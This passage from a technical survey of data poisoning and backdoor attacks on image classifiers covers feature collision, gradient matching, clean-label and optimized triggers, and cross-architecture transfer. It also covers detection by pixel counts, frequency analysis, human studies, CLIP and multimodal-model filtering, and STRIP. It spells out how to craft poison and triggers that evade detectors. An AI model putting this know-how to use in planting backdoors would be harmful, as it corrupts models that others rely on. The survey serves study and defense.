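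Once the target is just inside the polytope, however, nothing in this objective pushes it further in, and a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed all the weights at 1/k for k poisoned images, which pulls the target toward the center. This also removes the search for the weights, the slowest part of the calculation. For victims who trained only the last layer, crafting the poison took 47 minutes instead of about 1,000, and the success rate was a few points higher. For victims who fine-tuned all the layers, the success rate was 27 points higher with some further averaging to make the poison more robust.

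Aghakhani and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the choice of classes and targets. Their attack caused frogs to be classified as ships 47% of the time, but the average over all 90 pairs of classes was 41%. In a test on cars photographed from many angles, poison crafted from five views of a car worked on about half of the other views, 16 percentage points more than poison crafted from a single view.

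In the main experiments of both papers, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same 48,000 images as the victim's feature extractor. When the two training sets shared no images, the success rate of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and Bullseye Polytope lost most of its advantage. These lower rates are more relevant for an attacker who knows only what kind of images the victim uses.

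### Matching gradients when the victim trains from scratch

A victim trained from random weights has no fixed feature space for the attacker to target. Geiping and colleagues tested the two feature-space objectives on such victims, changing pixel values by up to 16 out of 255 in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Against a ResNet-18, feature collision succeeded in 1% of trials and the Bullseye objective in 4%. Their own method, gradient matching, succeeded in 90%.

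Gradient matching uses the product g·h, which measures how much a training step on the poison lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker takes one trained surrogate, keeps its weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to minimize

1 − (g·h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g is the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned images, and h that of the attacker's loss on the target. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the two gradients. The lengths vary greatly in the course of training, so the attacker could not match those at every stage anyway.

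The method needs a trained network and the images to poison, but not the rest of the training set. In most of Geiping and colleagues' tests, the attacker also knew the victim's architecture, a setting they call gray-box. They prove that the victim's training will lower the attacker's loss if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. But the attacker aligns them for only one set of weights, so whether they stay aligned has to be tested. In a test on a ResNet-18, the alignment was positive throughout training with the poison and mostly negative without it.

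Victims usually crop, shift and flip their training images at random (data augmentation), which can disrupt the pixel changes the attacker computed. Augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate recovered to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison. Each figure comes from only ten target images, with eight newly trained victim models per image.

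Because the attack needed so little computation, it could be used on much larger datasets. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 80% of trials. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

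They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its architecture. This is a real black-box test, but a small one, with a single target and five training runs. The bound was also much looser, at 32 out of 255. The attacker's class was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one, so the success rate was 20% by the usual definition for a triggerless attack.

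### Clean-label backdoors

Turner and colleagues found ways to make ordinary images hard to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues later made triggers more effective on correctly labeled images by choosing bird images that were hard to recognize as birds.

In the more effective of Turner and colleagues' two methods, the attacker takes a trained surrogate and changes each image, within a bound, to raise the surrogate's loss on the correct label. A changed image of a bird still looks like a bird to a person but is hard for the network to classify. The attacker then adds the trigger, and the victim's network learns to rely on it. Turner and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed as training proceeded. The loss stayed high, so the network had not learned to recognize the images by their other features.

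They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure and has similar data. With 75 poisoned images, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the trigger was added to otherwise unaltered images from the target class, even 1,250 poisoned images did so for only one class. These victims were trained without data augmentation. Augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but placing copies in all four corners worked because at least some of them survive any crop or flip. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker used a surrogate with a very different architecture, trained on another dataset with the same classes.

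The other method blends each image with one from a different class, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic images. It was less effective, possibly because the blended images are blurry. A network trained on them can learn to use the trigger only when an image lacks clear features, but most test images have clear features.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, left the images alone and optimized the trigger. Their attacker has some images of the target class and public images of a similar kind, but none from the victim's other classes. It trains a surrogate on the public images, fine-tunes it on the target class, and then computes one pattern δ that makes the surrogate even more confident about images it should already recognize:

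δ = argmin over δ of Σ L(F(x + δ), "bird"), summed over the bird images x

The pattern acts as a concentrated bird feature, so it is already evidence for the bird class, unlike an arbitrary square, which the victim's network must learn to connect with birds.

On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned birds gave a success rate of 97.4%. The same number of correctly labeled birds with an ordinary patch gave 2.6%, while wrongly labeled images with that patch gave 88.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images gave 85.8%, and on PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, three images were enough for 99.9%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

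Two details matter for judging these results. The pattern changes pixel values in the training images by up to 16 out of 255, but the attacker triples its strength at test time, which makes it easier for a person to notice in the attacked inputs. The surrogate and victim models were also both ResNet-18 networks in the main tests. Zeng and colleagues report that the pattern also works across architectures, and suggest that this is because it depends mostly on the images of the target class and little on a particular network's decision boundaries.

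*Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) combines an optimized trigger with gradient matching. The attacker has the victim's whole training set but does not know the architecture. The attacker first computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a clean surrogate misclassify many images of one class as another. The attacker then adds this pattern to images of the target class and adjusts them further by gradient matching, with h now computed on images that carry the trigger.

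On MNIST, the pattern alone had an average success rate of 78.7%, but only about 25% for some pairs of digits. Gradient matching raised the average to 97.0%. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a bound of 16 out of 255 in both training and testing, the full attack had a success rate of 91% to 99% when the surrogate and the victim model had the same architecture. When Lederer and colleagues held their own version of Narcissus to the same bound at test time, its success rate was 59% to 85%. Much of Narcissus's reported strength may therefore come from the stronger pattern at test time.

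Silent Killer's trigger is an adversarial example, so it will fool some networks that have never seen any poison. To measure what the poisoning adds, one has to subtract the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model from its success rate on the poisoned one. Lederer and colleagues plot this baseline in one of their experiments, but their comparisons with other attacks give only the total success rate. Their CIFAR-10 victim models also had a clean accuracy of only 82% to 86%, compared with about 95% for those of Zeng and colleagues. The attack may work differently on better-trained networks.

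### When poison carries over to another architecture

Networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another, though how often depends on the networks. The following success rates are for CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch on data with 1% poison. Sleeper Agent is an earlier backdoor attack that combines gradient matching with a colorful patch. Its figures come from Lederer and colleagues' comparison. The gradient-matching attack has no trigger and a bound of 8 out of 255, half that of the others, so the rows are more useful for seeing the effect of changing the surrogate than for ranking the attacks.

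| Attack | Surrogate | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: VGG11 | Victim: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | One ResNet-18 | 45% | 8% | 36% |
| Gradient matching | Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 7% | 37% |
| Gradient matching | Two of each victim architecture | 49% | 35% | 38% |
| Sleeper Agent | One ResNet-18 | Not given | 32% | 29% |
| Sleeper Agent | Several architectures, without the victim's | 63% | 55% | 42% |
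| Silent Killer | One ResNet-18 | Not given | 82% | 91% |
| Silent Killer | One VGG11 | 77% | Not given | 96% |
| Silent Killer | One MobileNetV2 | 32% | 78% | Not given |

Poison crafted on a ResNet-18 by gradient matching worked fairly well against MobileNetV2 but hardly at all against VGG11. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 both have shortcut connections that skip layers, which VGG11 lacks. Adding three more ResNet-18s as surrogates did not help against VGG11, but using surrogates with different architectures did.

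But that mixed group included two VGG11 networks, so the 35% is no evidence that the poison works on an architecture outside the group. The Sleeper Agent ensemble is a better test because it leaves out the victim's architecture each time. A paper that reports good transfer from an ensemble should list the ensemble's architectures.

Transfer also depends on the direction, so similarity between architectures cannot fully explain it. Silent Killer succeeded 91% of the time with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and MobileNetV2 as the victim, and 32% of the time with the roles reversed. In tests with a patch, Lederer and colleagues noticed that the attack works poorly when the attacker fails to find a good universal perturbation, and that this happened with MobileNetV2. A poor surrogate may therefore hinder the attack as much as an unfamiliar victim does.

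The attack's success also depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, when the victim fine-tuned every layer, a polytope built only in the last layer's feature space had a success rate near zero, even against a ResNet-50, one of the surrogate architectures. Building polytopes in several layers at once raised the rate above 60% for all the surrogate architectures. GoogLeNet, which was not a surrogate in this test and whose design differs more from the surrogates', remained very hard to attack. Aghakhani and colleagues also found it very hard to attack.

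An attacker can imitate a larger ensemble without training more surrogates by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Each random draw of units gives a slightly different surrogate. When victims fine-tuned all the layers, averaging over three draws per step raised Bullseye Polytope's success rate by 8.5 percentage points.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can observe the effect of its poison may be able to do without a surrogate. Let h(x) now stand for the attacker's loss when the poison is x, a list of d numbers. The attacker moves x a small distance μ in a random direction u, observes how much the loss changes, and repeats this for q directions. The estimate of the gradient is

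(1/q) Σ d · [h(x + μuᵢ) − h(x)]/μ · uᵢ

For example, take h = 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose gradient is (3, 4), and suppose the two random directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The slope along the first direction is 3, so it contributes 2·3·(1, 0) = (6, 0). The slope along the second is 4, so it contributes 2·4·(0, 1) = (0, 8). The average is (3, 4), the exact gradient. Two directions that pointed almost the same way would give a poor estimate, and this problem gets worse with more dimensions. A single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so ten directions reveal very little of its gradient.

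*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses this estimator for both poisoning and adversarial examples. The paper's bound on the estimator's error grows with d/q, so an attacker needs about twice as many directions to get the same precision for twice as many pixels.

The paper attacks two deep networks, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, but only at test time. The attacker looks for one pattern that makes the trained networks misclassify images from two ImageNet classes, with no retraining. The poisoning experiment attacks logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 1,000 artificial examples with 100 features each. The attacker adds the same vector to 15% of the training examples to lower overall accuracy. Averaged over ten trials, accuracy fell from 94% to below 70%, close to what an attacker with exact gradients achieved. This experiment is therefore no evidence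 that queries are enough to poison a deep network.

The attacker in this experiment also has an unusual kind of access. It solves

maximize over x, minimize over θ: g(x, θ)

where g is the training loss with poison x and model weights θ. It alternates between a small step on x and a small step on θ, and estimates both gradients from values of g. This avoids retraining the model for every query, but the attacker has to be able to obtain the training loss for any weights it chooses. Somebody who uploads images to a dataset, or sends inputs to a finished model, cannot do that.

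With more ordinary access, the attacker has to wait for the victim to train on each version of the poison before it can see the effect. With ten directions, every step takes ten training runs plus one for the unchanged poison as a baseline. An attack of 1,000 steps therefore takes

(10 + 1) × 1,000 = 11,000 training runs

If each run makes 200 passes through the data, as in Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the total is 2.2 million passes, or about 250 times the computation MetaPoison needs. The attacker could try all 11 versions of a step in 11 parallel training runs, but the 1,000 steps have to run one after another.

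Two deep networks trained on identical data from different starting weights end up slightly different, and so do their losses. If a small change to the poison affects the loss by less than this variation, the difference between two runs is mostly noise. The attacker then has to average over repeated runs, which takes more computation, or make larger changes to the poison. This problem hardly arises for Liu and colleagues, who used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because that model has a single best solution.

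The number of runs is manageable when training is quick. At one second per run, which is realistic for a small linear model or a new last layer on a frozen network, 11,000 runs take about three hours. The attacker can also reduce the number of directions by searching over a few settings, such as the position and color of a patch, instead of thousands of pixels.

If the victim retrains its model regularly, the attacker doesn't have to do the training, but the retraining must be very frequent. If the attacker can test one version of the poison per retraining, testing 11,000 versions takes 30 years with daily retraining and about 15 months with hourly retraining. The clean data would also have to stay much the same throughout, or the attacker could not tell whether a change in the loss came from the poison.

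Queries can be more useful for building a surrogate. An attacker who records a model's answers to many inputs can train another network to imitate them, a method also used to make adversarial examples. The attacker can then compute as many gradients as needed on the copy, without waiting for the victim to retrain.

### Generators and neural tangent kernels

The surrogate attacks described so far optimize each batch of poison separately. A poison generator is a network that takes a clean image and produces the change to it. Training the generator takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can then use it to alter new images with very little. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) describes one called DeepConfuse. Its training alternates between a surrogate classifier, which learns from the altered images, and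 the generator, which updates its weights to raise that classifier's loss on clean images.

Like DeepConfuse, the neural tangent generalization attacks that Yuan and Wu introduced are meant to ruin accuracy in general. The attacker in these cases is usually the data's owner, who wants to publish images that people can view but that are useless for training a model without permission. The owner therefore typically alters every image, whereas most of the surrogate attacks above altered 1% of the data or less.

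Neural tangent attacks replace the surrogate network with a formula. When the layers of a network are extremely wide, its training depends only on the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs is

K(x, x′) = the average over random starting weights of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output and ∇f its gradient with respect to the weights. Like the product g·h, this measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output for x. With squared error and a single training example x₁ with label y₁, the average output for x after training for a time T at rate η is

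K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁) · (1 − e^(−ηK(x₁, x₁)T)) · y₁

The trained weights do not appear in this expression, so the attacker no longer has to solve the inner level of the two-level problem. The attacker can differentiate the expression with respect to the pixels of x₁ and change those pixels to make the predictions worse. For a whole dataset, matrices replace the kernel values.

The formula does not describe any particular finite network, so the poison should not be tied to one architecture. Hapuarachchi and Xiong class the attack as black-box for that reason, and describe it as the first black-box attack to lower general accuracy while keeping the labels correct. But the attacker uses all of the training images it wants to spoil, along with their labels, so the attack would not count as black-box under Zhao and colleagues' definition.

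In a review that includes new experiments, Hapuarachchi and Xiong find that several other methods now protect data better than the neural tangent attack. One is DeepConfuse, and another adds noise that makes the images so easy to fit that a network learns little else from them. Ordinary image transformations and adversarial training, in which the victim trains on adversarial examples, both weaken the neural tangent attack. The altered images are also linearly separable, so a simple linear classifier can sort them into their classes. They say a user can check for this property to find out whether somebody has altered a dataset.

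## Finding a trigger by examining the training data

An auditor can look for poison in a dataset before anyone trains a network on it. The four main signs in the images and labels alone are hard edges, identical pixels in many images, content that does not fit the scene, and labels that do not fit the image. The 150 CIFAR-10 photographs with a small square and the label "bird" show all four.

A simple program can find the identical pixels. A 3-by-3 square in a color image consists of 27 numbers. The program reads the 27 numbers at one position in every image, counts how often each combination repeats, and then does the same at the next position. In the corner, one combination will appear 150 times, always with the label "bird". Photographs rarely match on all 27 values by chance, but plain white backgrounds and black borders do repeat, so a person still has to check the results.

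This count fails if the attacker blends the pattern into the photograph, because each pixel then depends on both. Averaging all the images in a class does not help much. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint pattern to 500 of the 5,000 bird images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The class average shifts by at most 0.8. If a pixel typically varies by 60 from one bird image to the next, the average of 5,000 images has a random error of about 60/√5,000, or 0.85, which is enough to hide the pattern.

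### Why one distortion score misleads

Attack papers often describe how well a trigger is hidden by comparing the poisoned image with the original. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common pair of measures is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² and PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared change over all n values in the image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts this error to decibels, with a higher number meaning a closer match.

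In a 32-by-32 color image, a 3-by-3 patch alters 27 of 3,072 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the MSE is 27 × 0.25 / 3,072, or about 0.0022. A faint overlay that changes every value in the image by 0.09 has an MSE of 0.09², or 0.0081.

| Measure | Patch | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 9 of 1,024 | All 1,024 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.5 (about 128 out of 255) | 0.09 (about 23 out of 255) |
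| Mean squared error | 0.0022 | 0.0081 |
| PSNR | 26.6 dB | 20.9 dB |
| Euclidean distance from the original | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The patch has a better PSNR than the overlay, although it can turn a gray corner white. PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so a large change to a few pixels lowers it only slightly. On a 224-by-224 image, the same nine-pixel patch would give 43.5 dB. The overlay does better on the largest change to any pixel, which is what a perturbation bound limits. Reporting only PSNR therefore makes the patch look like the smaller change, while reporting only the bound has the opposite effect.

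PSNR also ignores how the changes are arranged. If the overlay raises every value by 0.09, the photograph just looks a little brighter. If it raises and lowers neighboring pixels by turns, a checkerboard appears on every smooth surface. The PSNR is 20.9 dB in both cases. The structural similarity index (SSIM) can tell them apart, because it compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows:

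SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the pixel values in a window of the original image x or the altered image y, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1. In a uniform mid-gray area, the brighter overlay scores about 0.99 and the checkerboard about 0.10.

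Another measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a pre-trained network computes for the two images. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) reports both PSNR and LPIPS for its trigger, which bends the image slightly. It also includes residual maps, which are magnified pictures of the difference between the original and the poisoned image. Unlike a single score, a residual map shows where the changes are.

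All of these comparisons require the clean original, which an auditor does not have. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, make this point and conclude that a trigger can be plainly visible as long as it looks as if it belongs in the picture. They used an image-editing model to add objects such as a red flower or a harness to photographs of dogs. The change is large by any distortion measure, but nothing looks out of place. This is harder in a varied dataset, because a red flower looks more natural with a dog than with a truck. Some of their edited vehicles looked unrealistic.

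### Hard edges and the frequency spectrum

Pasted patterns have abrupt edges, which are easier to detect when an image is broken down into waves. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, represents an image as a sum of cosine patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. For an image g with N₁ by N₂ pixels, the strength of the pattern with frequencies k and l is

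D(k, l) = w(k) w(l) Σ g(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)k/N₁] · cos[π(y + ½)l/N₂]

where the sum runs over all pixels and the w are scaling constants.

A single row of four pixels can show the effect of a patch. The highest-frequency pattern for such a row is (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38). Its strength, without scaling, is the sum of each pixel times the matching number in the pattern. A smooth row such as (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) gives −0.02. Brightening the third pixel by 0.5 raises the strength to 0.44, about 20 times as large in magnitude. Brightening all four pixels by 0.09 leaves the strength unchanged, because the pattern's numbers add up to zero.

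Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, since colors mostly change gradually. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that the triggers of the time all added energy at high frequencies, for different reasons. Patches have sharp borders, and blending in an unrelated picture, such as the Hello Kitty cartoon, makes neighboring pixels differ more. Some optimized "invisible" patterns consist of high-frequency noise, and image generators leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge a small internal representation to full size.

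They then trained a detector, a network that takes the DCT of an image and classifies the image as clean or altered. The training data contained no real triggers; the altered examples were clean images with random white or colored blocks, noise, shadows, or a faint second image added. The detector identified 98.5% of images with real triggers, averaged over several kinds of trigger and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it identified 90.5% of images with a white square, while a detector trained on pixels identified 1.4%.

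Detecting 90% of the poisoned images may not be enough to prevent the backdoor. Half of the test images carried a trigger, and the published accuracies imply that the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the clean ones. In a training set with 150 poisoned images out of 50,000, it would flag about 136 of them along with roughly 1,150 clean images, so only about a tenth of the flagged images would be poisoned. An auditor could delete all the flagged images, since losing 2% of the clean data does little harm. But about 14 poisoned images would remain, and Yang and colleagues reached a success rate of 81% with only 20 random ones.

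The detector also needs clean data similar to the suspect dataset. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to German traffic signs, it still found nearly all the triggers but also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Fine-tuning it on 100 clean signs and altered versions of them cut the false alarms to about 17%, but also cut detection of the blended cartoon from 96% to 46%.

### Smooth triggers and later tests of the detector

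Zeng and colleagues next built a trigger without the high frequencies that make triggers easy to detect. Blurring ready-made patterns gave an average success rate of only 75.5%. To optimize the trigger instead, the attacker starts with a pre-trained classifier and repeatedly computes a change that moves images toward the target class, blurs that change with a low-pass filter, and adds the result to the trigger. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 84.5%.

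Detection became much harder. After fine-tuning on one blurred pattern, the detector recognized that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but missed other blurred patterns and the optimized trigger. Fine-tuning on 20,000 images, half of them with the optimized trigger, worked better. It then told images with that trigger from images without it with 82.5% accuracy, and found 89.4% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen. When the detector screened inputs at test time, the optimized trigger's success rate fell to 19.7%. But the defender had a copy of the attacker's trigger to train on, which a real auditor would not have.

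The frequency detector did worse in a later comparison, even on older triggers. In *VDC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it on six triggers and gave it only a small amount of clean data. On CIFAR-10, it found 74.3% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 18.3% of the clean ones. On 100 classes from ImageNet, where the images are much larger, it found only 17.2% of the poisoned images, and nearly all of those detections came from one trigger, a semi-transparent stamp. It did no better than chance on pasted patches, flagging 1.5% of the images that had them and 1.6% of clean images.

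Zeng and colleagues had found at least 97% of the triggers in large photographs of faces, so image size alone does not explain the failure. They had a full set of clean images for training their detector, which may explain part of the difference. The 98.5% is best read as the result for triggers known in 2021 and a defender with plenty of matching clean data.

### What people notice

Researchers have also asked people to find poisoned images. The "fooling rate" in these studies is the share of wrong answers, and it means little unless it is compared with the rate expected from guessing.

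For each type of trigger, Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 traffic sign images with a poisoned copy of each. Forty people, who had first learned how the attack works, judged whether each image was genuine, giving 2,000 answers per trigger type. Guessing would be wrong half the time. People spotted the older triggers easily, with at most 7.7% of answers wrong, but 28% were wrong for the warping trigger. They judged its poisoned images to be genuine 38.6% of the time. The images in which people most often spotted the warping trigger included a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

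People did clearly better than chance on the warped images, even though the paper calls these images undetectable by humans. The 2,000 answers come from 40 people who each judged the same 50 images, so the figure is less precise than one based on 2,000 independent answers.

Wang and colleagues used a similar design with 10 poisoned and 10 clean images, again with 40 people. For their own trigger, however, they instead asked participants to tell dogs with an added harness from dogs that had really worn one. Participants were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. This shows that the editing was convincing, but the test does not cover whether an auditor would notice that unusually many dogs in one class are wearing a harness.

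In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether people could spot a trigger hidden in images that an image generator had produced to enlarge a small dataset. For each of three datasets, they made 200 groups of one poisoned and four clean images. Twenty people, who had been told what triggers usually look like, had to pick out the poisoned image in each group. On average, they were wrong 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

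| Study | Trigger | Task | Wrong answers expected from guessing | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Pasted patch | Genuine or poisoned? | 50% | 7.4% |
| Nguyen and Tran | Warping | Genuine or poisoned? | 50% | 28.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Warping | Genuine or poisoned? | 50% | 35.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Added harness | Real or added harness? | 50% | 51.3% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Hidden in generated images | Which of five? | 80% | 80.2% |

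The 80.2% and the 28% cannot be compared directly, but relative to chance the 2026 trigger is still the better hidden of the two. One weakness is that Xiang and colleagues report no results for an easily visible trigger. In the two earlier studies, people caught almost all the obvious patterns, which confirms that they were paying attention. Without such a check, a result at chance level could also come from careless participants. Generated images also contain flaws that make a trigger harder to pick out, as Xiang and colleagues point out, so the result may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

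The tasks in all three studies differ from real auditing. Participants knew that half or a fifth of the images were poisoned, whereas an auditor might face three in a thousand and lose concentration. But an auditor can sort the data by label, which makes a repeated pattern easier to notice. Participants judged whether the images had been altered, so the studies do not measure how often people notice a wrong label.

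### Stickers and other physical triggers

A digital trigger at test time needs to exist only when the attacker submits the input, but a sticker on a road sign has to be there before the target car arrives. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who passes in the meantime can notice the sticker and remove it, which ends the attack. The same applies to traffic cones, reflective tape and mud on the road, which other researchers have proposed as triggers. An object left in place after the attack is also evidence.

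Wu and colleagues shorten this exposure with fluorescent ink, which is transparent in ordinary light and glows green under the attacker's ultraviolet lamp. In their outdoor tests, the attack worked better at night, and in daylight the pattern was not clearly visible from three meters or more. The attacker no longer needs a sticker that anyone can find, but must have a lamp close to the sign at the right moment. Wu and colleagues offer photographs and a one-minute video as evidence that the unlit ink is invisible, but they did not test this on human viewers.

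The ink hides the trigger on the road, but the poisoned training images have to show the glowing pattern for the network to learn it. In the main experiments, 5% of the training images carried a green polygon at 20% opacity and the attacker's label. An auditor of the dataset could therefore look for both the pattern and the wrong labels.

### Screening more images than anyone can look at

Visible flaws matter little if nobody inspects the images. At two seconds per image, one person could go through CIFAR-10 in 28 hours, but LAION-400M would take more than a century of full-time work, so nobody inspects datasets of that size by eye. Automated filters can inspect them instead, and the easiest sign for them to check is whether the label fits the image.

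One tool for this is CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions to match each image with its text. Given a list of class names, it can estimate how likely each one is for a new image without further training. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, score every training image by

−ln p(label | image)

where p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the label in the dataset. If CLIP gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for a real bird, the score is 0.1. If it gives "bird" a probability of 0.001 for a truck with a square, the score is 6.9. The trigger hardly matters, because a truck labeled "bird" is suspicious whether the pattern on it is a square, a faint cartoon or nothing at all.

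In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned, the full defense reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% in under three minutes. Two of these attacks changed only the labels. The CLIP score is one part of the defense, which also uses a network trained on the suspect data and then retrains that network to remove the backdoor. The 0.2% therefore does not measure how many poisoned images CLIP alone would find.

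Zhu and colleagues tested a method that asks a multimodal language model, a chatbot-like model that also accepts images, questions about each image. Some questions are general, such as asking for a short description. Others depend on the label. For an image labeled "airplane", the method might ask whether the object is designed to fly. If too few answers fit the label, the program removes the image. On CIFAR-10, the method found 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. On the 100 ImageNet classes, where the frequency detector had failed, it again found 99.9%, with 1.55% false alarms. It needed no clean data, and its detection rate was nearly the same for all six triggers.

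All of that poison had wrong labels. A bird image with a Narcissus pattern is still correctly labeled as a bird, so a filter of this kind should flag it about as rarely as a clean image. Xiang and colleagues give this as a reason for attackers to prefer clean-label poison, because a wrong label can be noticed even when the trigger is perfectly hidden. Xu and colleagues had to use the network trained on the suspect data to find clean-label poison, since that network learns the triggered images unusually fast.

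Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, automatically screened CC3M, a web dataset of about three million images with captions. Their filter flags images that lie far from their neighbors in feature space. It takes 15 minutes on four graphics processors, after about 100 processor-hours of training a CLIP model on the suspect data. Deleting the most unusual 10% of the images and retraining brought the success rate of most attacks below 1%, with little effect on clean accuracy, partly because the dataset contained many useless images, such as notices that a picture was no longer available.

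The filter also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles in CC3M, all with the same caption. They made up about 0.03% of the data, and no attacker is known to have planted them. Huang and colleagues suspected that models had learned the cake as an accidental trigger. They reconstructed one trigger pattern from their own CLIP model and another from a public model trained on a larger dataset. When added to ordinary test images, the patterns had success rates of 92.4% and 98.9%. Counting repeated captions would have found these pictures without any network.

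## Finding a trigger by testing the trained network

An auditor can also train a network on the suspect data and test how it behaves. Someone who receives a finished network without its training data can run some of the same tests. Most of them rest on one argument:

1. To work on any input, a trigger must have nearly the same effect every time.
2. Every input also contains evidence for its true class, and the trigger must outweigh that evidence.
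3. A network that has learned such a trigger therefore reacts to it more strongly than to anything in ordinary images.
4. A tester can measure this reaction without knowing the trigger.

The simplified classifier shows how the first two steps lead to the third. Let s = a + v·z now be the margin by which the score for "bird" exceeds the highest score for any other class. The network classifies an image as a bird when s is positive. Suppose a lies between −6 and −2 for images without birds. A trigger that makes the network classify all of them as birds needs a v above 6. If no ordinary feature, such as a wing or a beak, adds more than 3 to the margin, the trigger has at least twice the influence of any feature the network learned from real birds.

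The argument also implies that an attack becomes easier to detect as it becomes more effective. However, the first step fails if the attacker settles for a trigger that may work only on some inputs, and the third step assumes that the network learned the trigger in ordinary training. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the network looking exactly like an honestly trained one. But that attacker controls the training or its randomness, and someone who only supplies data controls neither.

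### Predictions that stay the same

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, screen inputs while the network is in use. They blend each input with 100 clean images, one at a time, and run the blends through the network. A bird blended with a frog looks like neither, so the network is usually unsure. If the input has a trigger that survives the blending, the network stays confident in the attacker's class. The measure is the average entropy of the predicted probabilities:

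H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. The entropy of a blend is 0 if the network puts all the probability on one class, and 1 if it divides it equally between two. An invented example with three blends shows the difference:

| Blended with | Clean bird | Entropy | Truck with a square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship | Bird 0.50, ship 0.50 | 1.00 | Bird 0.99, ship 0.01 | 0.08 |
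| A frog | Bird 0.25, frog 0.75 | 0.81 | Bird 0.99, frog 0.01 | 0.08 |
| A car | Bird 0.90, car 0.10 | 0.47 | Bird 0.99, car 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.76 | | 0.08 |

The tester sets the threshold by measuring the entropy of clean inputs and accepting a small share of false alarms. In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a threshold of 0.28 gave a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold, the clean bird in the example would pass and the truck would be flagged.

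Gao and colleagues describe a search for predicted classes that stay the same, but their formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blend. A network that classified the three blends as "ship", "frog" and "car" with high confidence would also score close to 0. Counting the predicted labels might work better for an overconfident network.

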